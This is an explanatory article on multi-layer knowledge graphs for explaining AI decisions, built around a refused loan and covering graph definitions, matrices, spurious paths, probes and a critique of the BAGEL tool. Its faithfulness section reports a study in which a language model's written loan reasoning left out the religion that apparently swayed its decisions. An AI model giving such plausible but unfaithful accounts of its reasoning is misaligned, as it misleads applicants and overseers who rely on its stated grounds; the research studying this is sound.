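# Multi-layer knowledge graphs for explaining and visualising AI reasoning and decisions

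## What these graphs are and what they are meant to explain

A multi-layer knowledge graph represents what an AI system knew, inferred or did as a network of named items, sorted into linked groups. Researchers and engineers build these graphs so that a person can trace an answer or decision back through the connections to what it was based on. The connections may not match what happened inside the system, and the graph alone cannot show whether they do.

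### A refused loan as a graph

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications, and the system refuses Maria, who paid two instalments on an earlier loan late. In a graph of this decision, Maria, the two instalments, the concept of high credit risk and the refusal are all nodes. An edge joins two nodes and carries the name of a relation, such as "paid late". Two nodes and the edge between them make a triple, which reads like a very short sentence:

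| Where the edge runs | Subject | Relation | Object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the facts | Maria | paid late | March instalment |
| Within the facts | Maria | paid late | June instalment |
| From facts to concepts | March instalment | is evidence of | high credit risk |
| From facts to concepts | June instalment | is evidence of | high credit risk |
| From concepts to decisions | high credit risk | is a ground for | refusal |

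A knowledge graph is a collection of such triples. *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (Schramm, Wehner and Schmid, 2024) defines it as a directed labelled graph, which means that every edge points one way and every node and edge has a name. In "Maria paid the instalment", for example, the edge "paid" points from Maria to the instalment. If $V$ is the set of nodes and $E$ the set of relations, the graph is a subset of $V \times E \times V$, the set of all possible triples.

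The loan graph has three graph layers: facts, concepts and decisions. An edge from one graph layer to another, like the one from a late instalment to high credit risk, is a cross-layer edge. Network scientists define a multilayer network more strictly, but the looser definition is enough to read this graph. The layers of a neural network are its successive stages of computation, called model layers here to distinguish them from graph layers.

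Most knowledge graphs also rely on an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of the kinds of things the graph may contain and the relations allowed between them. The bank's ontology might specify that a late payment is a kind of credit event and that only a customer can pay late. This keeps "arrears" in one file and "late payment" in another from becoming two unrelated nodes. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou, 2026) describes the same problem in drug-development reports at Sanofi, where "MeCN", "ACN" and "acetonitrile" all name one solvent and must share one node. The ontology in that paper serves only as a controlled vocabulary and a consistency check. Other systems derive new triples from old ones by running logical rules over the ontology.

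The idea behind knowledge graphs predates the term, which Google's Knowledge Graph made common in 2012. In 1956 Richard Richens, at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, implemented a semantic network on a computer as an intermediate language for machine translation, with concepts as nodes and relations as edges. M. Ross Quillian and others developed the approach in the 1960s. Hermann Helbig's MultiNet, described in his books of 2001 and 2006, is the closest in name to multi-layer knowledge graphs. Its "multilayered extended semantic networks" represent the meaning of sentences with about 140 predefined relations and functions, and its layers hold the attributes of concepts. Explanation came from a separate line of work, which Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, trace to expert systems such as MYCIN. This 1970s medical program applied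 rules to recommend treatment for infections, and could display the chain of rules behind a conclusion when a user asked why or how. NEOMYCIN's explanations (1982) also included the problem-solving strategy behind the choice of rules. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2025) lists uses in explainable AI before, during and after the building of a model.

### Where the nodes and edges come from

The term "multi-layer knowledge graph" does not refer to a single standard method. The three examples here each have two layers but otherwise have very little in common. The Sanofi graph has one layer for documents and passages and another for substances and processes. *Intent Graph* (2026) describes a tool for data analysts in which one layer holds concepts such as "success" and the other holds the columns of a dataset. Edges between the layers record whether the dataset has a column for a concept, only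 a stand-in, or neither. *OpenKAGE* (2026) puts an AI agent's memories of particular situations in one layer and the lessons it can share with other agents in the other.

The source of the nodes and edges matters more to anyone who wants an explanation. They come from four main sources, each suited to a different question about Maria's refusal.

| Source | A node in the loan graph | The question it can answer |
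| --- | --- | --- |
| Model internals | a pattern of activity in the network that goes with late payment | What was the network computing when it refused her? |
| External facts | an entry in the bank's payment records | Which known facts about her would support a refusal? |
| Written reasoning | a sentence the model wrote about her late payments | What grounds did the model give? |
| Recorded actions | a lookup of her credit file at 10:42 | What did the system do, in what order, with which data? |

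Graphs of model internals start from a network's activations, the numbers its units take as it processes an input. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) presents BAGEL, a tool that tracks how a network represents concepts from one model layer to the next and collects the results in a knowledge graph. Attribution graphs are also graphs of model internals. They show estimates of how the elements of a language model's computation affect one another on a single prompt.

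A graph of external facts exists before the decision is made. *Who is this Explanation for?* (Celino, 2020) gives the example of a recommender that suggests a web radio station to John because he loves hard rock, hard rock is a kind of rock, and the station broadcasts rock. The recommender works by following such paths through the graph, so the path is the reason for the suggestion. If a neural network makes the decision and someone looks up a supporting path afterwards, the path may have played no part in the decision, even if every link in it is true. In the Sanofi graph, 98.9% of entities can be traced to a source passage, directly or through one neighbouring entity. This helps an auditor check a fact, but it does not show how much that fact influenced a language model's output.

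Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Software can split this text into steps and turn the steps into nodes in a graph. The graph shows what the model wrote, but not whether that writing drove the decision.

A provenance graph is a record of actions built from logs. Chari and colleagues describe PROV-O, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard vocabulary for such records. It has entities (Maria's credit report), activities (the lookup that produced it) and agents (the screening program, or the clerk who ran it). An auditor can establish from this graph that the system opened the payment record before it refused the loan, but not how much the record affected the decision.

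A multi-layer graph can combine all four sources, which is a good part of its appeal. Combining them is also risky, because an edge from a database looks the same on screen as an edge from a model's own account of itself.

### Why neural networks need explaining

If the bank had used rules like MYCIN's, an employee could explain the refusal without a special method, by printing the rule that fired. A neural network has no such rule. It has a very large set of unlabelled numbers, which training adjusted until the outputs were right.

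Schramm and colleagues give four reasons to want an explanation as well as the output: to justify a result, to find risks and flaws, to repair the model, and to discover rules that the model has found but people have not. As an example of a flaw, they describe an image classifier that recognised horses correctly because all the horse pictures had the same watermark. Its score on those pictures did not reveal the problem. A loan model could make the same kind of mistake by relying on a form layout that happened to be common among defaulters.

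Maria wants to know about one decision, while a regulator may want to know about the model as a whole. Celino makes this distinction with a spam filter: a user can ask why the filter caught a particular email, or whether to trust the filter at all, and answering the second question requires explanations of a representative sample of emails. BAGEL provides the kind of explanation a regulator may want, since it describes how a network represents concepts over a whole dataset. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. A correct graph of Maria's refusal doesn't show whether the bank refuses everyone with two late payments, and a map of where the network represents late payment doesn't show whether it mattered in her case.

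### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two, and they consider an explanation that is plausible but not faithful the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

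The loan graph can fail in this way. Maria did pay late twice, late payment is evidence of credit risk, and credit risk is a ground for refusal, so a loan officer would accept every edge. But suppose the network would have approved her with the same payment record if her application had left out one sentence about her religion. Then the graph as a whole is a false account of why she was refused.

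In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on pairs of loan applications that differed in one attribute. One pair differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one version and approved the other. Its written reasoning cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a concern outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Religion did not appear as a reason in either. A graph built from the text of the rejection would have nodes for debt and risk but none for religion.

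One flipped pair is weak evidence, since a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. The stronger evidence is that, over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. It isn't certain that religion caused the difference, because another language model wrote the altered applications and may have changed other details too. Newer models may also behave differently.

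Asking people whether an explanation looks right will not catch such a case. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They are also wary of testing whether people do better work with an explanation than without one. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their results would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

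Language models make this worse because they are very good at sounding reasonable. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the imbalance between plausibility and faithfulness in their self-explanations to how developers train them.

No graph that a person can read is completely faithful, because five triples cannot hold everything that a large network computed about Maria. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. Faithfulness is still hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's "true reasoning" directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary between tasks and models.

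### Correlation and intervention

The religion test changed something and watched what happened. Much of the evidence behind knowledge graphs of neural networks is weaker than that, because it only records what goes together. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence with a ladder of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to the loan model, the rungs are:

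- Do refusals go together with late payments? (association)
- If someone deletes the late payments from a set of applications, does the refusal rate fall? (intervention)
- Would the model have approved this application, Maria's, without them? (counterfactual)

Evidence for one rung does not support a claim on the next. An edge labelled "caused" between Maria's late payments and the refusal of her application is a claim on the top rung, and a correlation across last year's applicants is far too weak to justify that edge.

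The same gap exists inside the network. Researchers often look for a concept there by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from the activations. If a probe can tell from the activations whether an applicant paid late, that at best supports adding a "late payment" node to the graph, not an edge from that node to the refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies late payment, that later model layers may never use the information, and that a flexible enough probe can score well on noise.

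Experiments have found that probes can detect information a model does not use and miss information it does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects, but swapping in activations from another image at those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap flipped the answer, although probes could read little about the count. A graph built from probe scores would therefore have placed its most confident nodes in the final layer, on activations that no longer affected the answer.

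A failed intervention can also mislead, by making information look unused when the model is using it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but transplanting the activations at any single position transferred it 0% of the time. The task did transfer when the experimenters changed nearly all the positions together, because the model had spread the information over so many positions that changing one was not enough.

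A mortgage experiment comes closest to Maria's case. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, gave Google's open model Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that matched in credit score, income and the other financial details and differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically White name. Approval rates showed no racial gap. The authors then took the activations $h^l$ at each model layer $l$, at the point where the model gives its decision, and averaged the difference within the pairs:

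$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(h^l_{i,\text{Black}} - h^l_{i,\text{White}}\right)$$

The length of this vector grew from 0 to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer, so the network was carrying a strong signal about race that had no visible effect on its decisions. To test whether the signal could affect them, the researchers added it back during processing, replacing $h^l$ with $h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$, where $d$ (+1 or −1) sets the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sensitive layers in the middle of the network, this reversed nearly all the decisions, though mostly in only one direction. In another model, Qwen2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

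This evidence is interventional, but it is still easy to draw the wrong edge from it. Apart from the baseline of 0, the values of $\alpha$ ran from 5 to 40, so even the smallest nonzero value was five times the average difference that the names produced. The evidence supports an edge from race to refusal if the edge means that amplifying the signal can change a decision, but not if it is meant to explain why the unmodified model turned down a particular applicant.

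## How layers are defined and connected

The loan graph sorts five items into facts, concepts and decisions, which is enough for a human reader. A program that searches the graph for reasons needs stricter rules that specify whether an item can belong to two layers, which edges can connect different layers, and what counts as a path.

### The standard definition

Kivelä, Arenas and colleagues (2013), in *Multilayer Networks*, reviewed more than twenty competing names for networks with several kinds of node or connection, and fitted them all into one definition:

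$$M = (V_M, E_M, V, \mathbf{L})$$

Here $V$ is the set of items and $\mathbf{L}$ lists the graph layers. $V_M$ is a set of pairs that each place one item in one graph layer. Each edge in the set $E_M$ runs from one of those pairs to another, so $E_M \subseteq V_M \times V_M$.

In the loan graph, $V$ has five members and $\mathbf{L}$ has three graph layers, which allows 15 pairs. $V_M$ contains only five of them because each member appears in only one layer. For example, Maria appears only among the facts and the refusal only among the decisions. $E_M$ has two edges within the facts and three cross-layer edges.

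$\mathbf{L}$ is in bold because it can hold more than one set of layers. Kivelä and colleagues call each set an aspect. If the bank also wanted to track time, the kind of node would be one aspect and the day another, and a graph layer would be a combination such as (facts, Monday). Each added aspect multiplies the number of layers. One network of international trade in their review has a layer for each of 97 categories of goods in each of 12 years, or 1,164 in all.

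The definition identifies an edge only by its two ends, without naming the relation, so "Maria paid the March instalment late" and "Maria disputes the March instalment" would be the same edge. A multi-layer knowledge graph must therefore add a label to every edge.

### Multiplex networks and model layers

Much of the research on multilayer networks concerns a narrower type, the multiplex network. *Multilayer network science* (Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a network in which nodes represent the same entities in every layer and cross-layer edges connect only copies of the same entity. For example, people connected on several social media platforms form a multiplex network, with one layer per platform.

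In *Cognitive modelling with multilayer networks*, Stella, Citraro and colleagues (2022) describe a network in which one layer joins words that sound alike, such as "mat" and "cat", and another joins words with similar meanings, such as "cat" and "kitty". A path from "mat" to "kitty" has to switch layers at "cat", so it has three steps if the switch counts as a step and two if it doesn't. Kivelä and colleagues leave this choice to the modeller, because changing from a train to a plane takes a traveller some effort, while switching between social circles often takes very little. The choice can also change an explanation, since a system that shows users the shortest path may pick a different path depending on whether it counts switches.

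The loan graph is not multiplex, since none of its items has a copy in another layer.

The designers of a neural network fix the number and order of its model layers, so everyone who inspects the network finds the same ones, whereas graph layers are chosen by whoever builds the graph. *The State of the Art in Multilayer Network Visualization* (2019) stresses that layers come from the subject under study and that the modeller has a good deal of freedom in choosing them. One analyst might file "late payment" under facts and another under concepts. A network with forty model layers could yield a graph with three layers or with forty. In a forty-layer graph, the concept of late payment might have a copy for each model layer. An edge between two neighbouring copies would then mean only that the same label fits both, and would not show whether the network computed the later one from the earlier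 one.

### The loan graph as a matrix

A program usually stores such a graph as a supra-adjacency matrix, which is a table of zeros and ones. Here the rows and columns stand for, in order, Maria, the March instalment, the June instalment, high credit risk and the refusal. A 1 means an edge runs from the row's item to the column's item.

$$A = \left(\begin{array}{ccc|c|c}
0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0\\
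0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0\\
\hline
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1\\
\hline
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0
\end{array}\right)$$

The lines divide the matrix into blocks. The blocks on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, hold the edges within each graph layer, and only the fact layer has any. The other blocks hold cross-layer edges. The top middle block has a 1 for each late instalment that is evidence of high credit risk. *Towards real-world complexity* (2015) notes that in a strict multiplex network these off-diagonal blocks have entries only along their own diagonals, because each item can only connect to itself in other layers. *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (2014) notes that in general the blocks need not be square. The block from facts to concepts, for example, has three rows and one column.

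The matrix above can represent a general multilayer network, although Stella and colleagues write that such networks require tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions. Kivelä and colleagues prefer the matrix when layers don't all contain the same items, because a tensor needs a slot for every item in every layer. In the loan graph, 10 of the 15 slots would be empty, and a program that mistakenly averaged over all 15 would report an average of one-third of an edge leaving each node instead of one.

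Multiplying the matrix by itself finds the two-step paths. To get the entry for Maria and high credit risk, multiply Maria's row by the column for high credit risk, term by term, and add up the results:

$$0\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 0 = 2$$

Each 1·1 is a place where one edge ends and another begins, so there are two such paths, one through each instalment. The full result is

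$$A^2 = \left(\begin{array}{ccc|c|c}
0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1\\
\hline
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
\hline
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0
\end{array}\right)$$

The other two entries count the paths from each instalment to the refusal. Multiplying by a third factor of $A$ gives one nonzero entry, a 2 for Maria and the refusal. A fourth factor gives only zeros because no path is that long.

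The 2 doesn't measure how strong the case against Maria is. The matrix doesn't record whether the bank needs both late payments to refuse her or only one. It also leaves out the relation names, so the count would be the same if the June edge were labelled "is evidence against".

### How merging layers can invent a path

Deleting the layer labels from the loan graph would not change its paths. Each item is in only one graph layer, so the same five edges would remain. Deleting the labels causes problems when an item has copies in more than one layer.

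Suppose the bank keeps a graph of Maria's case with one layer per day. On Monday, the system used her credit score to refuse the loan. On Tuesday, a notice of a third late instalment arrived and lowered the score. The score appears in both layers, and the edge between its copies runs from Monday to Tuesday only, since Tuesday's score can't affect Monday's. The graph has three edges:

- Monday's score → Monday's refusal
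- Monday's score → Tuesday's score
- Tuesday's notice → Tuesday's score

There is no path from the notice to the refusal. The only edge out of the notice leads to Tuesday's score, and nothing leaves Tuesday's score. Now merge the two copies of the score into one node. With the rows and columns in the order notice, score, refusal, and without the loop that the merger creates on the score, the matrix and its square are

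$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 in the corner of $B^2$ represents a path from the notice to the refusal. Anyone who followed this path would conclude that the bank refused Maria partly because of a late payment it didn't yet know about.

Wehmuth, Ziviani and colleagues (2020), in *You Shall not Pass*, call these paths spurious. They show that such paths also distort measures of a node's importance that depend on how many shortest paths run through it. To avoid this, they search for paths while the copies are still separate and combine the copies only when reporting results.

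The order of events can't be recovered from the merged graph, because different histories can produce the same graph. *Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) gives two sequences of events that become identical when the times are removed, although a path exists in only one of them. If the notice had arrived on Monday morning, before the refusal, merging would still have produced $B$, but the path would have been real.

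People call merging layers "flattening", but Kivelä and colleagues call it "aggregation". They use "flattening" for rearranging a tensor into one large matrix, which keeps every copy of a node separate and so adds no paths.

### Where cross-layer edges come from

Kivelä and colleagues found that most multiplex data covered the connections within layers but not the strength of those between them. Transport was an exception because London's transport authority had good data on how long passengers take to change lines. In an explanatory graph, there is no such obvious way to measure the strength of the link from "paid late" to "high credit risk". Builders obtain it in several ways, each prone to a different error.

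A person can draw the edge. For example, a credit officer who knows the bank's rules can mark a late instalment as evidence of high credit risk. But that edge describes the bank's policy, and the network may have learned something else.

Matching text takes fewer resources, and its mistakes are more mundane. Software that links a record to a concept when their names match will miss synonyms unless an ontology lists them. It may also link a note that reads "no late payments" to the concept "late payment". A language model can catch some of these errors, but the edge then depends on the model's output.

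A probe can link a pattern of activations to a concept. But as with the vision models that count objects, the concept may be easy to read at a place in the model where it no longer affects the answer.

Experimenters can also measure influence by deleting a fact and checking whether the output changes. This is better evidence, but it can miss edges when either of two facts is enough to produce the output. Suppose the network refuses anyone with at least one late instalment, and a person was late in both March and June. Deleting either instalment alone leaves the other, so the refusal stands. Testing one fact at a time would therefore produce no edge from either instalment, although together they fully account for the refusal. Deleting both would reveal this, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since even ten facts have 1,023 combinations. Deletion tests can also produce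 false edges if the change is much larger than any found in the network's normal inputs.

Edges built from logs show the order of events, but not whether one event depended on another. A gap in the graph can mean either that nothing happened or that the software was not set up to record what happened.

### How errors add up along a path

An explanation usually needs several edges in a row, and a single wrong one can spoil it. Take the path from Maria to the March instalment, on to high credit risk and then to the refusal. Suppose its three edges are correct with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one edge makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that the whole path is correct is

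$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.684$$

Nearly a third of such paths would contain at least one wrong edge, even though the least reliable edge is correct 80% of the time. Longer paths are generally more likely to contain an error. If a path has ten edges, each correct with probability 0.95, the whole path is correct only about 60% of the time.

Assuming that edge errors are independent is convenient but often wrong, because the same program may have drawn all the edges. The assumption makes little difference in this example, since the path's reliability must lie between 0.65 and 0.8 however the errors are related. The upper limit is 0.8 because a path can't be more reliable than its weakest edge. The lower limit is the case where the errors never coincide, so the error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 add up and 35% of paths contain an error.

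It matters more when a graph has two paths to the same conclusion. Suppose the edges through the June instalment are as reliable as those through March. Under independence, the probability that at least one of the two paths is wholly correct is

$$\left(1 - (1 - 0.72)^2\right) \times 0.95 \approx 0.876$$

where 0.72 is $0.9 \times 0.8$, and both paths share the final edge. This looks reassuring, but if the program that misread March also misread June, the second path adds nothing and the figure falls back to 0.684. Software that puts the probabilities into the matrix and multiplies will get neither number. It adds the two paths together and returns 1.368, which isn't a probability at all.

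### Marking what the data cannot support

*Intent Graph* handles doubtful cross-layer edges by marking the kind of support each one has. In the paper's example, Anna, an analyst at a film company, wants to know what successful movies have in common. Her dataset has 3,201 movies and 16 columns. The concept layer of the knowledge graph divides "movie success" into box office, audience and critical success. The data layer holds the columns and the relations among them.

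Bridge edges connect the two layers, and the tool marks each as available, a proxy or missing. Box office success connects to the columns for production budget and worldwide gross, so its data are available. Critical success connects only to ratings, and one of them, the IMDB rating, comes from audiences, so it is a proxy for what critics thought. A third concept, awards, has no column, and the tool reports it as missing. Anna learns this before drawing a chart, and decides to treat the audience and critics' ratings as separate measures.

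The "missing" mark is the most unusual of the three. In most graphs, a concept with no edges could mean that the data don't exist or that nobody looked for them, and the mark removes that doubt. The standard definition requires every edge to have two ends, so a graph that follows it strictly would need a placeholder for the absent column. The loan graph could use the same marks. The bank's records might cover late payments directly, include past punctuality as a proxy for willingness to repay, and contain nothing on job security.

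A language model builds the knowledge graph in three passes, using the question and the names and types of the columns. The first pass produces the concepts, the second matches them to columns, and the third adds the bridge edges and the relations among columns. Some of those relations are labelled causal, but they come from the model's general knowledge, not from tests on the data. Analysts can correct the graph, and the tool reapplies their corrections when it rebuilds the graph. The paper describes a study with 10 to 12 participants but presents the evaluation as future work, so it is still unknown whether the graph helps analysts.

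The intent graph named in the title is a separate structure that records the analyses Anna could carry out and the steps between them. It deliberately merges nodes. For example, two of her lines of enquiry end at the same comparison of critics' ratings across genres, which the tool shows as one node. Unlike the merged credit score, this node records each route that led to it.

### Could a plain graph with typed nodes do the same?

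For storage purposes, a multilayer graph is an ordinary graph in which every node has a type. Kivelä and colleagues convert a typed graph into a multilayer one by treating each type as a layer, putting each node in the layer of its type, and keeping the edges as they are. *Zoo Guide to Network Embedding* (2023) defines a multilayer network as one kind of network with typed nodes and edges. The loan graph loses nothing in the conversion, and copies such as "score on Monday" and "score on Tuesday" can be stored as two ordinary nodes.

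Unlike layers, node types don't record which nodes are copies of the same thing. Kivelä and colleagues compare two ways of drawing a transport network. In one, airports, railway stations and ports are separate nodes with different types. In the other, each city is a single item that can appear in an air layer, a rail layer and a sea layer. They call the two almost but not quite equivalent, because only the second treats the airport and the station as the same city. An engineer could add a "same as" relation to the first version, but this would in effect recreate the layers.

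Explicit layers also make some checks easy to state. If the bank requires every decision to rest on a concept and never directly on a raw fact, the block from facts to decisions must contain only zeros. In the loan matrix, this is the top right block, and all its entries are zero.

Some questions can only be answered by comparing layers. Stella and colleagues describe a model of English vocabulary in which about 8,000 words were linked by paths through four layers of meaning, sound and grammar. Only 1,000 were connected to one another within every layer separately. When researchers simulated how children acquire words, the larger group grew smoothly, while the smaller one appeared abruptly around age seven or eight. A graph without layers, or types that serve the same purpose, would have shown only the larger group.

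Using multiple layers isn't always worthwhile. Aleta and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the layers are, and note that a single merged network may be enough if they contain largely the same information.

For explanations of AI decisions, the best reason to use explicit layers is probably that they keep sources separate. The bank's database and the model's chain of thought may both include Maria's late payment in June. If source is a second aspect, alongside the kind of node, the graph holds two copies of that payment, and somebody has to justify the edge between them. If both are nodes of type "fact", a program is likely to merge them, and a path that starts in the bank's records can then continue through a claim found only in the model's chain of thought.

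## Mapping concepts across a neural network's layers

A neural network's activations aren't labelled with concepts, so drawing them as a graph of concepts requires finding the concepts first. BAGEL, the tool for image classifiers from *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, does this by training one probe for every concept at every model layer. It then compares how often the probes detect a concept in a class of images with how often images in that class are labelled with it.

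### How BAGEL builds its graph

BAGEL first needs to know which images show which concepts. Some datasets come with such labels. For the others, it uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to decide whether a picture shows, for example, pointed ears. The frequency of concept $c$ in class $y$ is then

$$p_{\text{dataset}}(c\mid y) = \frac{N_{y,c}}{N_y}$$

where $N_y$ is the number of images in the class and $N_{y,c}$ is the number of those labelled with the concept.

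Next, the tool runs the images through the network and records the activations. Units in a convolutional network respond separately at each position in the image, and BAGEL averages these responses to get one number per unit. For an image $x$, model layer $\ell$ yields a list of such numbers, $\phi_\ell(x)$. The probe $g_\ell^{(c)}$ is a logistic regression, which adds up the numbers using learned weights and turns the sum into a probability that the concept is present. BAGEL averages these probabilities over the class:

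$$p^{(\ell)}_{\text{model}}(c\mid y) = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{x \in y} g_\ell^{(c)}\big(\phi_\ell(x)\big)$$

The graph has a node for each class and each concept. An edge joins a class to a concept if the dataset probability, or the model probability at any layer, reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the user changes it. The edge is green if both probabilities reach the threshold, blue if only the dataset's does, and red if only the model's does. The researchers interpret blue as a bias in the data that the network did not learn, and red as a bias of the network's own.

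Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of huskies, 70 of which show snow, and the probes at three model layers give these averages:

| Model layer | Dataset probability | Model probability | Edge from husky to snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.70 | 0.44 | blue |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.58 | green |
| Late | 0.70 | 0.83 | green |

A user who looks at one model layer at a time sees snow become easier to detect with depth. For the network as a whole, the edge's colour is ambiguous because this edge meets the published conditions for both green and blue. An edge is green if the model probability reaches the threshold at some model layer, and blue if it falls short at some model layer.

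The averages also don't show how the probe's scores for snow varied between photographs. An average of 0.58 could mean that the probe gave scores near 1 for 58 photographs and near 0 for the other 42, or that it gave scores near 0.58 for all 100.

### What BAGEL found

The researchers applied BAGEL to eight convolutional networks, from the small AlexNet to the much deeper ResNeXt101. The five datasets covered huskies and wolves, kit foxes and red foxes, cats and dogs, skin lesions, and architectural styles.

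DenseNet121 was one of the networks trained to tell huskies from wolves. Its graph for a late block of layers had red edges to "forest", "mountain" and "wood". The researchers suggest that the network had learned to associate these backgrounds with one of the two animals, perhaps the wolf. In the fox example, most edges were green, but those to "brown" and "forest" were red, and those to "grassland" and "white underside" were blue.

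These examples are hard to check. The fox graph comes from ResNet50, which is not among the eight networks listed in the paper. The published concept lists for these animals include some fur and eye colours, but not "brown" or any backgrounds such as forest or mountain.

Across the datasets, probes detected colours and textures mainly in early model layers and object parts in later ones. Earlier studies of vision networks found the same progression, but BAGEL may exaggerate it by averaging over positions, which discards spatial arrangement. An ear, for example, is distinguished by the arrangement of its edges, so early model layers could hold more information about ears than these probes can detect.

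### The comparison with other methods

The paper compares BAGEL with two other methods. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, and measures whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations using only a few features at a time from a large set.

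For each dataset, the researchers took the five concepts that the labels tied most closely to one class, and measured what share of them each method also ranked near the top. BAGEL has two ways of ranking concepts. Its F1 score checks whether the dataset and model probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold, while its Jensen–Shannon (JS) score measures how far apart they are. Averaging the paper's detailed results over the eight networks, with each method at its best block of model layers, gives:

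| Dataset | TCAV | Sparse autoencoder | BAGEL, F1 | BAGEL, JS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huskies and wolves | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Skin lesions | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Foxes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Architecture | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The paper concludes that BAGEL is often strong and consistent and that it outperforms TCAV. The results don't really support the claim about TCAV. Each BAGEL ranking beats TCAV on only two of the five datasets. BAGEL does better overall only if you pick the better ranking for each dataset after seeing the results, and even then it wins on three, ties on one and loses on one.

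The F1 ranking is consistent, but the scores may depend mostly on the dataset. On four of the five datasets, the best score is exactly the same for all eight networks, despite their differences. The test rewards methods for reproducing the labels, and BAGEL trains its probes on those labels. TCAV measures what the class scores respond to. If a network ignored a concept that was common in its training images, TCAV could rightly rank that concept low and lose points for it. The researchers caution that the highest recall doesn't necessarily mean the best explanation.

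The cats and dogs dataset could have provided a stronger test because it has a deliberate colour bias, with white dogs and black cats. However, its published concept list has no colours, only items such as "whiskered" and "floppy-eared". If that list is complete, the scores can't show whether any method found the bias.

### How a red edge can appear by mistake

BAGEL gives rare concepts extra weight when it trains the probes, so that a probe can't do well by always answering "absent". These balanced class weights are common practice, but they change what the probe's output means. Take a probe that can find nothing useful in the activations and has to give every image the same probability $p$. If the concept appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the images, the balanced loss is

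$$-\pi\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\ln p \;-\; (1-\pi)\cdot\frac{1}{2(1-\pi)}\ln(1-p) \;=\; -\tfrac12\ln p-\tfrac12\ln(1-p)$$

The fraction $\pi$ cancels out, and the loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$. A probe that has learned nothing will therefore output 0.5, even for a concept that appears in only 4% of the images. Since 0.5 is also BAGEL's threshold, BAGEL adds a red edge to the graph, and the user mistakes the probe's failure for a bias in the network.

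Balancing also inflates the probabilities that probes give for rare concepts, even when the probes have learned something. If a concept appears in 10% of the training images, a balanced probe's output of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Correcting for the concept's rarity means multiplying those odds by 0.1/0.9, which lowers the probability to about 0.14. The paper reports the balanced weights but no such correction.

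Red edges would be suspect even without the weights. The probe for "forest" was trained on the same labels that BAGEL counts to get the dataset probability. If it detects forest in many more wolf pictures than are labelled "forest", it is making errors according to those labels. The errors may still be informative, for example if the network represents wolves and forests so similarly that the probe can't separate them. But "forest", "mountain" and "wood" could also have red edges because they were rare and their probes were poor. Publishing each concept's frequency and each probe's accuracy beside the edge would help distinguish these cases.

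### From detecting concepts to connecting them

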